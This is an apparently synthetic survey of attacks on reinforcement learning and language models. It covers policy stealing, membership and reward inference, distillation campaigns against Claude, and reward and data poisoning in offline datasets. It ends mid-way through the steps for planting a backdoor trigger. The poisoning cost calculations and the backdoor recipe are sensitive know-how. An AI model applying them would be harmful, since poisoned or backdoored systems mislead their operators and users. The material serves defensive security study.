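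In cryptography, a protocol that is secure against malicious parties is usually also secure against semi-honest ones. Hazay and Lindell (2010) explain why there are exceptions in *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security*. Suppose two parties each hold a bit, only Party 2 should learn whether both bits are 1, and the protocol has Party 1 send its bit to Party 2. If Party 2 holds a 0, the answer is always 0, so Party 2 should learn nothing about Party 1's bit, but the protocol reveals it. The protocol still meets the definition for malicious parties, because a malicious Party 2 could have submitted a 1 to the trusted third party and learned the same bit. It fails the semi-honest definition, which requires Party 2 to submit its real bit. Hazay and Lindell remove this discrepancy by letting a semi-honest party change its input too.

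In machine learning, the gap between passive and active attackers is much wider. If the news site learns to discard suspicious clicks, the competitor can still see which article the site shows. A defender therefore has to deal with observation and interference separately.

The order of moves also matters in both fields. *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (Lindell and Pinkas, 2009) requires corrupted parties to choose their inputs independently of the honest parties' inputs. Secrecy alone doesn't ensure this, because with some encryption schemes a bidder in a sealed auction can turn a rival's encrypted bid of $100 into an encrypted bid of $101 without reading it.

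Wang and colleagues find a similar effect in bandit problems. Suppose someone between the readers and the algorithm wants the site to give up on A. If they see which article the site has chosen, they need to spoil the reward only when that article is A, which becomes rare once the algorithm starts to avoid it. If they must commit first, they have to spoil A's reward in every round in case the site chooses it. For one of the algorithms that Wang and colleagues analyse, an attacker who sees the choice can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds T with a budget that grows with the square root of T. An attacker who commits first needs a budget proportional to T. Over a million visits, the first attacker needs about a thousand changes and the second about a million, ignoring constant factors. Choosing articles at random helps only against the attacker who commits first, because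 the other attacker sees the result of the random choice.

### Where the comparison fails

Most people who interact with a learning system have no protocol to deviate from. For example, no rule prescribes which article a reader should click on. Someone who wants to promote B sends the same message by clicking as someone who finds B interesting, so a zero-knowledge proof has nothing to check. The site can enforce rules such as one account per person, but these only limit who may click and how often, not which article they choose. Similarly, a driver who slows down every time a self-driving car is behind them may be teaching it something false without breaking any traffic law.

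A protocol that is secure against malicious parties does not stop poisoning because, as Lindell and Pinkas note, this kind of security permits input substitution. If one of several hospitals submits records of invented patients, the protocol will correctly train a model on data that includes them. The other hospitals cannot look for suspicious records because the protocol keeps every hospital's records secret.

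How much harm a party can do with false inputs depends on its role. The servers that Jagielski and colleagues studied have no data of their own to falsify, so they could corrupt the model only by tampering with the calculation, which malicious security would prevent. A dishonest client, however, can poison the model with false data while following the protocol.

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) shows that false inputs can also expose other people's data. Its simplest case is a classifier that labels a new record by a majority vote among the three most similar training records. Suppose an attacker knows a patient's details, including the correct label, "recovered", and wants to find out whether the patient's record was used for training. The attacker contributes two copies of the record, one labelled "recovered" and the other "died", and a third, almost identical record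 also labelled "died". The attacker then queries the trained model with the patient's details. If the patient's own record is in the training data, it and the two copies are the three closest records, and "recovered" wins by two votes to one. If it is not, the near-copy takes its place and "died" wins.

The attack gives less clean results on neural networks, but it still works well. Tramèr and colleagues added eight false examples to a standard set of training images, about 0.02 per cent of the data. This raised the share of targeted images that they correctly identified as training data from 7 to 59 per cent, at a false-positive rate of one in a thousand. The attacker contributed data once, before training, and afterwards only queried the model, all of which a maliciously secure protocol would have allowed.

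Repeated training weakens the comparison further. Within a single run of a secure protocol, the parties must fix their inputs before they learn the result. But if the hospitals update their model every month, each can study this month's model before choosing next month's data. A dishonest hospital can therefore mount an adaptive attack over the year, even if each run is perfectly secure.

### Two meanings of "active"

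Machine learning researchers call an attacker active if it influences training, whereas cryptographers call it active only if it deviates from the protocol. Much of the confusion comes from work on federated learning, in which participants train copies of a model on their own data and send the updates to a server that combines them. Nasr and colleagues call an attacker passive if it only observes the genuine computations and active if it alters the updates it sends. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) describes this as "roughly mirroring" the distinction between honest-but-curious (semi-honest) and malicious adversaries.

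An attacker can be active and still be what cryptographers call honest-but-curious. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack in which one participant trains its copy of the model to do the shared task and also to recognise a property it wants to detect in other people's data, such as whether the people in their photos wear glasses. Its updates push the shared model towards representing that property more distinctly, so the other participants' updates reveal more about it. The paper calls this attacker active but adds that cryptographers would still call it honest-but-curious, since it sends well-formed messages and the honest-but-curious model doesn't restrict the values a party feeds in.

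The cryptographic label is open to dispute because it depends on where the protocol's designers draw the line between a party's input and its instructions. In one of the training schemes that Melis and colleagues describe, each participant has instructions to return the gradient for the shared task. A participant who returns the gradient for a different task has broken those instructions, unless the whole update counts as its input.

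Mazzone and colleagues deal with the conflict by giving each attacker two labels. An "ML-active" attacker influences the model during training, and a "crypto-active" attacker departs from the protocol. This yields three combinations, because they treat any crypto-active attacker as potentially ML-active too. The table shows how the two vocabularies apply to some common cases.

| What the attacker does | Machine learning usage | Cryptographic usage |
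|---|---|---|
| Follows the protocol and studies the messages it receives | Passive | Passive |
| Follows the protocol but supplies invented records | Active | Passive |
| Adds errors to the computation | Active | Active |
| Sends chosen queries to a finished model | Passive | No label, unless the query itself runs as a secure protocol |

The row on invented records matters most to someone buying a system. A supplier who advertises "active security" in the cryptographic sense promises a correct calculation on whatever data participants supply. This doesn't protect against a participant who supplies false data, though such a participant runs some risk of discovery. Mazzone and colleagues suggest that the other participants could examine the updates or the final model, or require everyone to commit to a dataset in advance.

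Writers can avoid ambiguity by using "semi-honest" and "malicious" only for protocols, and by calling an attacker active whenever it changes the data the system learns from or the environment the system acts in.

### Queries to a frozen model

Neither "passive" nor "active" quite fits an attacker who sends chosen queries to a model that has stopped learning. Nasr and colleagues class this attacker as passive, because the attacker doesn't modify the learning process. But the attacker picks the inputs, and can therefore test the model on ones that would never come up in ordinary use. Queries can also disrupt a model's service to other people, as in the energy-latency attacks that NIST describes. This is presumably one reason why NIST treats query access as a separate capability in its taxonomy.

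A cryptographer would count the querying attacker as a party only if the model answers through a secure protocol. In that case the attacker may be malicious in the full sense. Jagielski and colleagues cite earlier work in which a client tampered with the computation of its own queries and stole the model's parameters.

An attacker who can query the system is best described separately, by recording which inputs they can choose and how many queries they can send. The operator should also find out what happens to the queries afterwards. If engineers add them to the next training set, the attacker is supplying training data and is therefore active. Querying a robot can itself be an intervention. For example, an attacker might block a pavement to see how a delivery robot responds.

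## Assessing what an observer can learn

An observer may want a working copy of a policy, the reward function it was trained on, details of its training environment, or evidence that its training data included a particular person's records. Each requires a different kind of access, and hiding one does not hide the others.

### A working copy of the policy

The simplest way to copy a policy is behavioural cloning. The observer records situations and the actions that followed, then trains a network to predict the action from the situation. A rival who films a delivery robot could do this with the footage. The weakness of this method is that once the copy makes a mistake and ends up somewhere the robot never went, it has no example to follow.

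Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) reduces this problem by training the copy in the environment or a simulation of it. A second network learns to distinguish the copy's behaviour from the original's, and the copy earns a reward when the second network confuses the two. Since the copy trains on the results of its own actions, it also learns to recover from its mistakes.

*Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that used GAIL to copy policies for Cart-Pole, a simulated task in which the agent balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right. The attacker could run the policy in its normal environment and see each state and action, but did not know its network or learning algorithm. To identify the algorithm, the attacker first trained 50 policies with each of five algorithms, recorded 50 action sequences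 from each policy, and trained a classifier to predict which algorithm had produced a sequence. The classifier was right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The attacker then ran GAIL with the predicted algorithm, and repeated the process until the copy earned as much reward as the original.

When the original policy was trained with PPO, the copy's action probabilities were very close to the original's in 97 per cent of states. A policy that Chen and colleagues trained from scratch with the same algorithm behaved quite differently, so the attack had copied the original's particular behaviour as well as learning the task. The choice of algorithm mattered, since in one run with the wrong one the copy never matched the original's reward. Cart-Pole is a very small problem, though, and these results don't show how much footage it would take to copy a self-driving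 car's policy.

Owners sometimes watermark a policy by training it to respond in a set way to a series of states that never occur in normal use. The copies Chen and colleagues made performed as well as the originals but did not reproduce the watermark, so the owner could not have used it to prove theft.

An attacker who can only send queries also has difficulty knowing which situations to ask about. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack called Stealthy Imitation that addresses this problem. The attacker clones the policy from its answers, measures where the clone and the original differ, and uses the result to shift the queries towards situations the original actually encounters.

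One possible defence is to make the behaviour less informative. Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, train several good policies together so that someone who clones the mixture gets a bad policy. For example, if one robot always passes a lamp post on the left and another always passes it on the right, a copy that averages their steering drives into the post. This protection would weaken if the observer could tell the robots apart and clone just one.

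### Rehearsing on the copy

A copy also lets an attacker practise in private. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, recorded 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 steps of a Cart-Pole policy without interfering, and built a copy from each recording. Their attacker also saw the rewards and had a replica of the environment. The attacker aimed to make the original policy drop the pole by falsifying its observations.

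In the first experiment, the attacker used the copy to learn when to interfere. Against a policy trained with deep Q-learning, an attacker using the copy made from 5,000 steps reduced the reward by about 491 out of a possible 500, with an average of 7.1 false observations per episode. With the copy made from 1,000 steps, the attacker did nearly as much damage but used an average of 10.6 false observations. However, this experiment assumed that every false observation would produce the action the attacker wanted.

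The second experiment tested whether small changes that misled the copy would also mislead the original. With 5,000 recorded steps, these changes altered the original's action about 175 times in a 500-step episode. The figure fell to 78 with 2,500 recorded steps and to 3.3 with 1,000. A short recording was therefore enough to learn when this policy was vulnerable, but not how to fool it. Policies trained with PPO were easier to fool from a short recording, with about 75 successes per episode from only 1,000 recorded steps.

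The attacker does all of this rehearsal on their own computer, so the victim's logs show nothing unusual until the real attack begins. A defender who waits for signs of tampering will miss the preparation.

### Copying a language model

Copying a language model is called distillation. The copier sends the model prompts, keeps the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

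Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic says they collected over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, sending many variations of the same prompts to target skills such as programming. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gives the copier intermediate steps to train on. Three US government agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuse six companies of similar campaigns in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). China rejects the accusations. The published figures measure how much text the companies collected but don't show how closely their models came to match the originals.

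In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* estimated that new measures had cut data collection by 90 to 99 per cent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* attributes the drop to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning and reports a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. The government agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers to make the data less valuable.

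These defences depend on spotting the copier's accounts or prompts. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that foreign buyers have also been purchasing logs of other people's conversations. Such a buyer is purely passive, so the model's owner sees only ordinary customers.

### The reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The observer records states and actions, proposes a reward function, computes the best policy for it, and adjusts the reward function until that policy matches the recorded behaviour. This normally requires knowing how the environment responds to each action. Lei and colleagues classify it as a privacy attack because a reward function can encode what a company or a person values.

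In the corridor of five squares, entering the bottom square gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9. Suppose the owner has attached a secret reward x to the top square. An observer who knows everything else sees the agent move down from square 1, the square next to the top. Moving down from there is worth 0.81 and moving up is worth x, so x must be at most 0.81, but it could be 0.5, 0 or −10. The agent's moves from the other squares give only looser limits, because those squares are further from the top.

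An observer who could lengthen the corridor and let the agent relearn could estimate x more precisely. If x is 0.5, the agent keeps moving down from square 1 while the goal is seven steps away, because the goal is then worth 0.9⁶, or 0.53. At eight steps the goal is worth only 0.48, and the agent turns round. The observer then knows that x lies between 0.48 and 0.53. But this works only on a system that is still learning, and changing the corridor makes the observer an active attacker.

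Language models can give away more, because they assign a probability to every answer. Suppose developers train a model to maximise a reward r, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model. If the training fully succeeds, then for any two answers to a prompt x,

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β [ log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)) ]

where π gives the probabilities under the trained model and π₀ those under the starting model. If training doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another, the first scored higher by β log 4, or about 1.39β. The observer needs the probabilities from both models, which anyone can compute if the developers publish the weights. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the result is an estimate.

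An observer may find it easier to query the model directly. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, in effect using it as a reward model for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning.

### The training environment

A policy can also reveal where it trained. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) noticed this in *How You Act Tells a Lot* when they removed all the obstacles from a simulated map and the agent still followed its old route around where they had been. It had memorised the map instead of learning to navigate.

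They then tried to recover floor plans from navigation policies. Each plan was a grid of 7 by 7 squares, and the agent sensed the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions. The attacker could query the policy but not see its parameters. They knew the reward function and some rules of architecture, such as that walls are one square thick and that all the free space connects. The attack was a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection:

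1. Generate a set of random floor plans that obey the rules.
2. Train a policy on each plan.
3. Score each plan by how often its policy agrees with the target policy.
4. Keep the best plans, and make new ones by splicing pairs of high-scoring plans and changing a few squares at random.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end take the plan with the highest score.

Across 20 test plans, this method recovered 95.8 per cent of the map, or about 47 of 49 squares, when the target policy gave a probability for every action. It recovered 89.6 per cent when the policy gave only its chosen action. Random search recovered 68.6 and 61.3 per cent in the same two cases. Withholding the probabilities hides slightly more of the map, but not enough to keep a building's layout secret. Real buildings are much larger, and step 2 gets slower as the map grows.

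An attacker who already has a list of possible environments can train policies in each one and record how well they perform in all the others. The attacker trains a classifier to identify a policy's training environment from these results, then tests the target policy in the same way and classifies it. Pan and colleagues used this method to tell which of five levels of surface friction a simulated racing car had trained on, with 94.3 per cent accuracy. The attacker must be able to run the policy in environments of their choice, so footage of the car on one track would not be enough.

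Both attacks exploit policies that overfit their training environment. Pan and colleagues suggest that training a policy to perform well in many environments would also make it harder to tell where it was trained.

### The training data

Membership inference is harder for reinforcement learning than for image classifiers, because there is no correct label on which the model might be suspiciously confident. *TrajDeleter* (2024), a paper on making policies forget data, found that the training loss was almost the same for trajectories in an offline dataset as for others. (A trajectory is the record of one episode, step by step.)

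Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by comparing whole sequences of actions. They attacked policies trained offline to make simulated robots hop, run or walk. The attacker could watch the finished policy act, collect similar data and train "shadow" policies with the same algorithm. To train a classifier, the attacker paired each shadow policy's behaviour with trajectories that started from the same state, some from its training data and some not. The classifier learned to tell the two kinds of pair apart and was then applied to the real policy.

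The classifier's accuracy exceeded 84 per cent for single trajectories and 97 per cent for groups. It fell markedly when the attackers shuffled the actions during training, so the classifier relied heavily on their order. A patient with a long history, or one who contributed several episodes, is therefore more exposed than these methods' results for single records suggest. However, accuracy can overstate the threat, because an attacker who wants to identify one patient in a large population needs a very low rate of false alarms, which accuracy does not measure.

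Language models trained with verifiable rewards, such as a check on a mathematical answer, pose another difficulty because the training set contains prompts but no answers to memorise. The model writes its own answers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, look instead for changes in the model's behaviour on each prompt. Their method, DIBA, needs the model's weights from before and after reinforcement learning, and a way to check answers. It typically samples four to eight answers to a prompt from each model, and compares how often the two models are right and how much the word probabilities have changed. A classifier, trained on prompts whose membership in the training set is known, combines these measurements into a score.

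Liu and colleagues tested DIBA on competition mathematics with two Qwen models, of 3 and 7 billion parameters, which they trained with GRPO and a variant called DAPO. DIBA scored a randomly chosen training prompt higher than a randomly chosen unused prompt 71 to 84 per cent of the time. At a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, it identified between 7 and 15 per cent of the training prompts, while older methods identified at most 1.6 per cent. These estimates are rough because the test had only 508 prompts, so this rate in practice allows no false positives.

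DIBA did little better than guessing on prompts the model could already solve every time. When all the answers in a group get the same score, GRPO gives each a credit of zero, so the reward does not change the model. On prompts where the model's success rate was still changing, DIBA ranked the training prompt higher up to 94 per cent of the time.

Liu and colleagues present DIBA as a tool for people who suspect that a company has trained on their problems without permission, but anyone else with the weights could use it. A company can prevent this version of the attack by offering its model only through a website and keeping the starting model private.

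### One release or a series of updates

A frozen release is easier to copy because every recording shows the same policy. A system that keeps updating is more likely to expose its recent data. Suppose a clinic's system displays a treatment's estimated success rate, which is 60 per cent after 20 patients and 61.9 per cent after one more. The number of successes must have risen from 12 to 13, so the new patient recovered. Anyone who knows who visited the clinic that day now knows that person's result. A single release after all 21 patients would have shown only that 13 recovered.

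Most policies show only the action they choose, so they leak less than they would if they showed their estimates. If the clinic's system only recommends the better of two treatments, most patients' results will not change the recommendation. But when the recommendation switches after a single patient, an observer can infer whether that patient's result was good or bad. Updating on a hundred patients at a time would hide each patient's result better.

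The same comparison is possible with neural networks. Liu and colleagues compared a trained model with its public starting model, but an observer could also compare this month's release with last month's, and the differences would point to prompts that the developers used in between. This may not work well for small updates, because in Liu and colleagues' experiments DIBA's accuracy was close to chance early in training and improved as the model trained repeatedly on the same prompts.

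Batched training gives observers some of both advantages, because each version stays fixed long enough to copy and each new one can be compared with the last. Copiers can also switch to new models quickly. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect what an observer sees. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's records. A training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

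Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

The algorithm must use randomness, usually noise added to totals or gradients. A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Ignoring δ, at ε = 1 any result is at most about 2.7 times as likely with a person's data as without it.

Differential privacy limits every membership inference attack, including those not yet invented. At ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly flags one non-member in a thousand can correctly identify at most 2.7 members in a thousand. DIBA's best result at that false positive rate is 154 in a thousand. Taken at face value, this means the training it attacked did not satisfy differential privacy for any ε below about 5.

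For offline training, the definition applies directly: the dataset goes in and the policy comes out. Online, it demands too much. A hospital's system should recommend different treatments to patients with different conditions, but ordinary differential privacy would require each patient's own recommendation to be nearly independent of their condition. Researchers therefore use two variants:

- **Joint differential privacy** applies the limit to what everyone else sees. A patient's data may shape their own treatment but must have little effect on the recommendations to all other patients, even if those patients compare notes. The hospital still holds the true data, so patients have to trust it.
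- **Local differential privacy** adds the noise before the data leave the person's own device. Nobody has to trust the operator, who never sees the true data.

The news site, where 12 per cent of readers click on article A and 8 per cent on B, shows how much more data a local scheme can require. Each reader's browser could report the truth three times out of four and the opposite otherwise, which gives ε = log 3, or about 1.1. The site would then record clicks from 31 per cent of the readers who saw A and 29 per cent of those who saw B. Because the gap is halved and the reports are noisier, the site needs about nine times as many visits to tell which article is better as it would with accurate reports.

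If readers trust the site, it can count the true clicks and add noise only to the total. If 5,000 of a day's 10,000 visitors see A, chance alone makes the number of clicks vary by about 23 either way. For a single nightly update, the same ε requires noise of only about 1.3 clicks. Updating after every visitor requires more noise, because each click affects thousands of later totals. The site can reduce the noise by adding it to subtotals over blocks of visits and reusing those subtotals, but the noise in a running total may still reach about 65 clicks. After a million visits it grows only to about 110, while the variation due to chance grows to 230.

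The general theory also shows that local privacy increases regret more than joint privacy does. *Private Reinforcement Learning with PAC and Regret Guarantees* (Vietri, Balle and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for problems with a finite table of states and actions, joint privacy need not change the main term in the regret, which grows with the square root of the number of episodes. It adds only a smaller term that matters less as learning goes on. *Local Differential Privacy for Regret Minimization in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Perchet and colleagues, 2021) shows that local privacy multiplies the main term by about 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, regret is roughly ten times as high, and the learner needs about a hundred times as many episodes to reach the same average loss.

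In offline reinforcement learning, how much privacy protection reduces performance depends on how well the dataset covers each state and action. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Differential Privacy* (2022), Qiao and Wang add noise to the counts of what happened after each action in each state, and report almost no loss of performance on medium-sized datasets. In medical data, for example, changing a count by a few patients makes little difference for a treatment that thousands received, but it can swamp the evidence on one that only five received. Large neural networks don't keep these counts, so engineers usually limit each record's effect on the gradient and add noise to the gradient instead. Mazzone and colleagues note that this may make the model less accurate.

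The privacy guarantee weakens when repeated releases use the same person's data. If twelve monthly updates each satisfy ε = 0.5 and all train on the same patient's records, the total ε for that patient can reach 6. If each update uses only the previous policy and that month's new patients, the total for each patient stays at 0.5. Keeping old experience in a buffer for retraining therefore weakens the guarantee, even if nobody ever sees the buffer's contents.

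Differential privacy protects people's records but not the policy as a whole, so an observer can copy a policy trained with it as easily as any other. It hides the influence of any one trajectory, which does little to hide information that affects every trajectory in the dataset, such as a floor plan. The reward function may also remain exposed. In *How Private Is Your RL Policy?* (2021), Prakash, Husain and colleagues trained policies with differentially private algorithms on FrozenLake, a small grid game, and then used inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the rewards. They concluded that the algorithms' privacy guarantees were not enough to protect the reward function.

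## Assessing an attacker who can change a fixed dataset

An attacker who can edit a training file must make all their changes before training starts, but has plenty of time to plan them. They may be able to read every record first and test changes by training their own policies. They get no feedback once training starts, and they may not know which algorithm the engineers use. The insider at the news site is in this position every night, and so is anyone who can edit a file of preference pairs for a language model.

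Attackers who can change a fixed dataset differ in how much of it they can see. A hospital that contributes to a shared dataset may see only its own records, while whoever merges the hospitals' files sees all of them.

### The smallest change that works

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, treat the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks a target policy π†, then looks for the smallest change to the recorded rewards that makes the learner adopt it:

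minimise ‖r − r⁰‖ subject to Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state s and every other action a

Here r⁰ is the list of true rewards, r is the altered list, and ‖r − r⁰‖ measures the total change. Q gives the values that the learner computes from the altered dataset, and the margin ε ensures that the target action has a strictly higher value than any other action. In this case, the learner estimates the average reward and the likely next states for each action in each state, then computes the best policy for those estimates. The attacker knows the learner's method and changes only the rewards.

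Liu and Shroff pose the same problem for bandits, where each value is just an average reward. Suppose the news site now scores each visit by the share of the article that the visitor reads, from 0 to 1. In one day's log, it showed article A 900 times, with an average of 0.8, and article B 100 times, with an average of 0.5. The insider wants B to lead by a margin of 0.01. They must therefore lower A's average by some amount x and raise B's by some amount y, so that x + y = 0.31. Changing all of an article's records equally is the cheapest way to shift its average, which makes the sum of the squared changes

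900x² + 100y²

The sum of squares is smallest when 900x = 100y, so y is nine times x. The insider lowers A's average by 0.031, to 0.769, and raises B's by 0.279, to 0.779. The sum is then 8.65, and the size of the attack is its square root, about 2.94.

This attack alters all 1,000 records, because spreading the change across many records gives a smaller sum of squares than concentrating it in a few. It also does not enforce the upper limit of 1 on each reward. If the rewards were clicks, the insider could only switch a record between click and no click. They would then change only B's records, since closing the gap takes 31 switches there but 279 among A's.

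When there are several states, the attacker can also rely on a false reward in one state to affect the agent's choices in others. In the corridor example, a false reward of 2 turned the agent round in all three squares, but any reward above 1/0.81, or about 1.23, would have been enough. Even discounted twice from square 3, such a reward would still exceed the reward of 1 for moving down.

Ma and colleagues prove that the attack can install any target policy, provided that the file contains every action in every state at least once. They also show that, if the cost is the square root of the sum of squares, it satisfies

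½(1 − γ) Δ √n_min ≤ cost ≤ ½(1 + γ) Δ √T

T is the number of records, and n_min is the number of records for the rarest state-action pair. Δ is the largest amount, across all states, by which the target action falls short of the best alternative, including the margin. For the news site, γ is 0, Δ is 0.31, n_min is 100 and T is 1,000, so the cost must lie between 1.55 and 4.90. A defender can calculate these bounds from a clean file without solving the attacker's problem.

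The attacker has less freedom against a learner that can represent only some policies. For example, Ma and colleagues also attack a controller whose action is always a linear function of the state. The attacker then has to choose a target policy that the controller could have learned from some set of rewards.

### Rarely tried actions

B's records were the better target because there were fewer of them, so each one had more influence on the average. If the site shows A n_A times and B n_B times, the cheapest attack costs

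0.31 / √(1/n_A + 1/n_B)

With 500 showings each, this comes to 4.90. With 990 for A and only 10 for B, it is 0.98.

The same thing happens with clicks. In the site's original log of 10,000 visits, the click rates were 12 per cent for A and 8 per cent for B. If the site showed A 9,000 times and B 1,000 times, the insider can put B ahead by changing 41 non-clicks on B into clicks. If it showed each article 5,000 times, the insider needs to reverse 201 responses. The user with fifty accounts could not carry out even the smaller attack in one day, because the site would show B to only about five of the accounts.

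Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, tried such an attack on real click data from Yahoo's front page. The log held 8,000 visits and 20 articles, and the algorithm chose an article according to the type of user. The attacker knew the algorithm and aimed to make it show one type of user the article it rated worst for them. This took 82 false clicks for the most common type of user, 19 for the rarest and 9 for a type in between, or at most about 1 per cent of the log. The calculated changes included fractions of a click, so the attacker tested 10,000 ways of rounding them in advance and kept the one that worked with the fewest changes.

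The false clicks also affected other users. The attacks on the most common and the rarest types changed the article shown in about half of all later visits, often enough that the site might notice. The attack on the middle type changed it in only 7.5 per cent of them.

Coverage, meaning how well a dataset represents the situations and actions that matter to a good policy, affects security as well as performance. An attacker can most easily falsify the data on actions with few records, but has nothing to alter if an action has no records. *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) studies several learners that train on the same dataset, and proves that if any combination of actions is missing, changing rewards cannot guarantee success against every type of learner.

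The difficulty of an attack also depends on how the learner treats uncertainty. Some bandit algorithms encourage exploration by adding a bonus to rarely tried actions, which helps an attacker who wants to promote one. Most offline algorithms are pessimistic and reduce the estimated value of actions with little data. Suppose the news site subtracts 1/√n from the average reward of an article it has shown n times. A, with 900 showings, then scores 0.767. If the site has shown B only 16 times, B's penalty is 0.25. Even if the insider raises all of B's rewards to the maximum of 1, B scores only 0.75 and still ranks below A. To promote B, the insider would have to lower A's average as well.

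### Attacks on simulated robots

For larger problems, researchers usually test attacks on D4RL, a public collection of recordings of simulated robots. On its scale, random actions score about 0 and an expert policy scores about 100.

*Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) assumes that the attacker can read the whole dataset and change its rewards but doesn't know the learner's algorithm. The attacker trains one bad policy by reversing the sign of every reward, and also trains several good ones. The attacker then raises the rewards of recorded actions that resemble the bad policy's and lowers the rewards of those that resemble the good policies'. The budget is large, since the total change may equal that of reversing the sign of 30 per cent of the rewards.

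| Recordings | Algorithm | True rewards | After the attack | All signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert policies | TD3+BC | 91 | 76 | 13 |
| Hopper, medium and expert policies | TD3+BC | 106 | 82 | 17 |
| HalfCheetah, training history of a medium policy | IQL | 44 | 38 | 1 |
| Walker2D, one medium policy | CQL | 82 | 73 | 68 |
| Walker2D, training history of a medium policy | IQL | 80 | 32 | 0 |
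| Hopper, training history of a medium policy | CQL | 85 | 30 | 1 |

On average, the targeted attack reduced the score from 81 to 55. Reversing 30 per cent of the signs at random reduced it to 69, and almost all of that drop came from the last dataset. Tests that use only random corruption can therefore make an algorithm look much safer than it is. Even the targeted attack understates the worst case, because a simpler method borrowed from attacks on online training did more damage on the HalfCheetah training history, where it cut the score from 44 to 2.

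An attacker who can edit states and actions doesn't need to touch the rewards. Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out to remove coverage. They measure it with the concentrability coefficient, the largest value of

d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

where d(s, a) is how often the policy that the learner is aiming for would take action a in state s, and μ(s, a) is how often the dataset shows it. If a good driver brakes hard in 2 per cent of steps but only 0.1 per cent of the records show hard braking, the ratio is 20. Zhou and colleagues argue that for a sequence of steps these ratios can multiply, so that two such steps in a row could give 400. They note that their analysis treats the steps as independent.

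One attack sorts the recorded steps into a few types, finds the rarest short sequences, and slightly changes their values until each sequence resembles a common one. It altered 1 per cent of the data, changing each state or action by no more than 5 per cent of its size. Across four tasks and four algorithms, returns fell by 83 per cent on average, and by 90 per cent when the attacker first trained an agent on the clean data and used its internal features to sort the steps. An attacker with access to only 1 per cent of the dataset cut one walking policy's return by 70 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for an attacker with full access.

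Deleting the rare sequences did less damage than altering them, so lost coverage can't fully explain the attack's effect. The attack also worked against behavioural cloning, which ignores rewards, so engineers who audit only the reward column would miss it.

Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ask how an attacker should divide a budget among the records. They estimate a record's influence from its temporal difference (TD) error, the gap between target and old estimate in the Q-learning update. If record i has TD error δᵢ and the attacker changes it by cᵢ, the problem is to

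maximise Σᵢ |δᵢ| cᵢ subject to Σᵢ cᵢ² ≤ C

The solution makes each change proportional to the record's TD error. The insider at the news site followed the same rule and changed each of B's records nine times as much as each of A's, because each had nine times as much influence on its article's average.

In one test on Walker2D, a policy trained on clean data with CQL, a widely used pessimistic algorithm, had a return of 3,718. Random noise reduced this to 3,152. Changing randomly chosen records in the most harmful direction reduced it to 2,129. Equal changes to the records with the highest TD errors reduced it to 929, and proportional changes reduced it to 681. Most of the damage therefore came from choosing the right records and the right direction. Dividing the budget optimally added less damage, and in one of the seven budget settings for CQL, equal changes did slightly more damage. Qiu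 and colleagues describe their changes as hard to detect but report no detection tests.

These attacks make the finished policy perform badly all the time, so engineers may notice when they test it. A backdoor avoids this by making the policy fail only when a trigger appears. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, plant one by altering the 5 per cent of records with the highest TD errors. In each record, the attacker:

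1. sets one sensor reading to a high but normal value that conflicts with related readings, which creates the trigger;
2. replaces the action with a harmful one that is still close to the recorded actions, so that a pessimistic algorithm will accept it; and
3. assigns a high reward.

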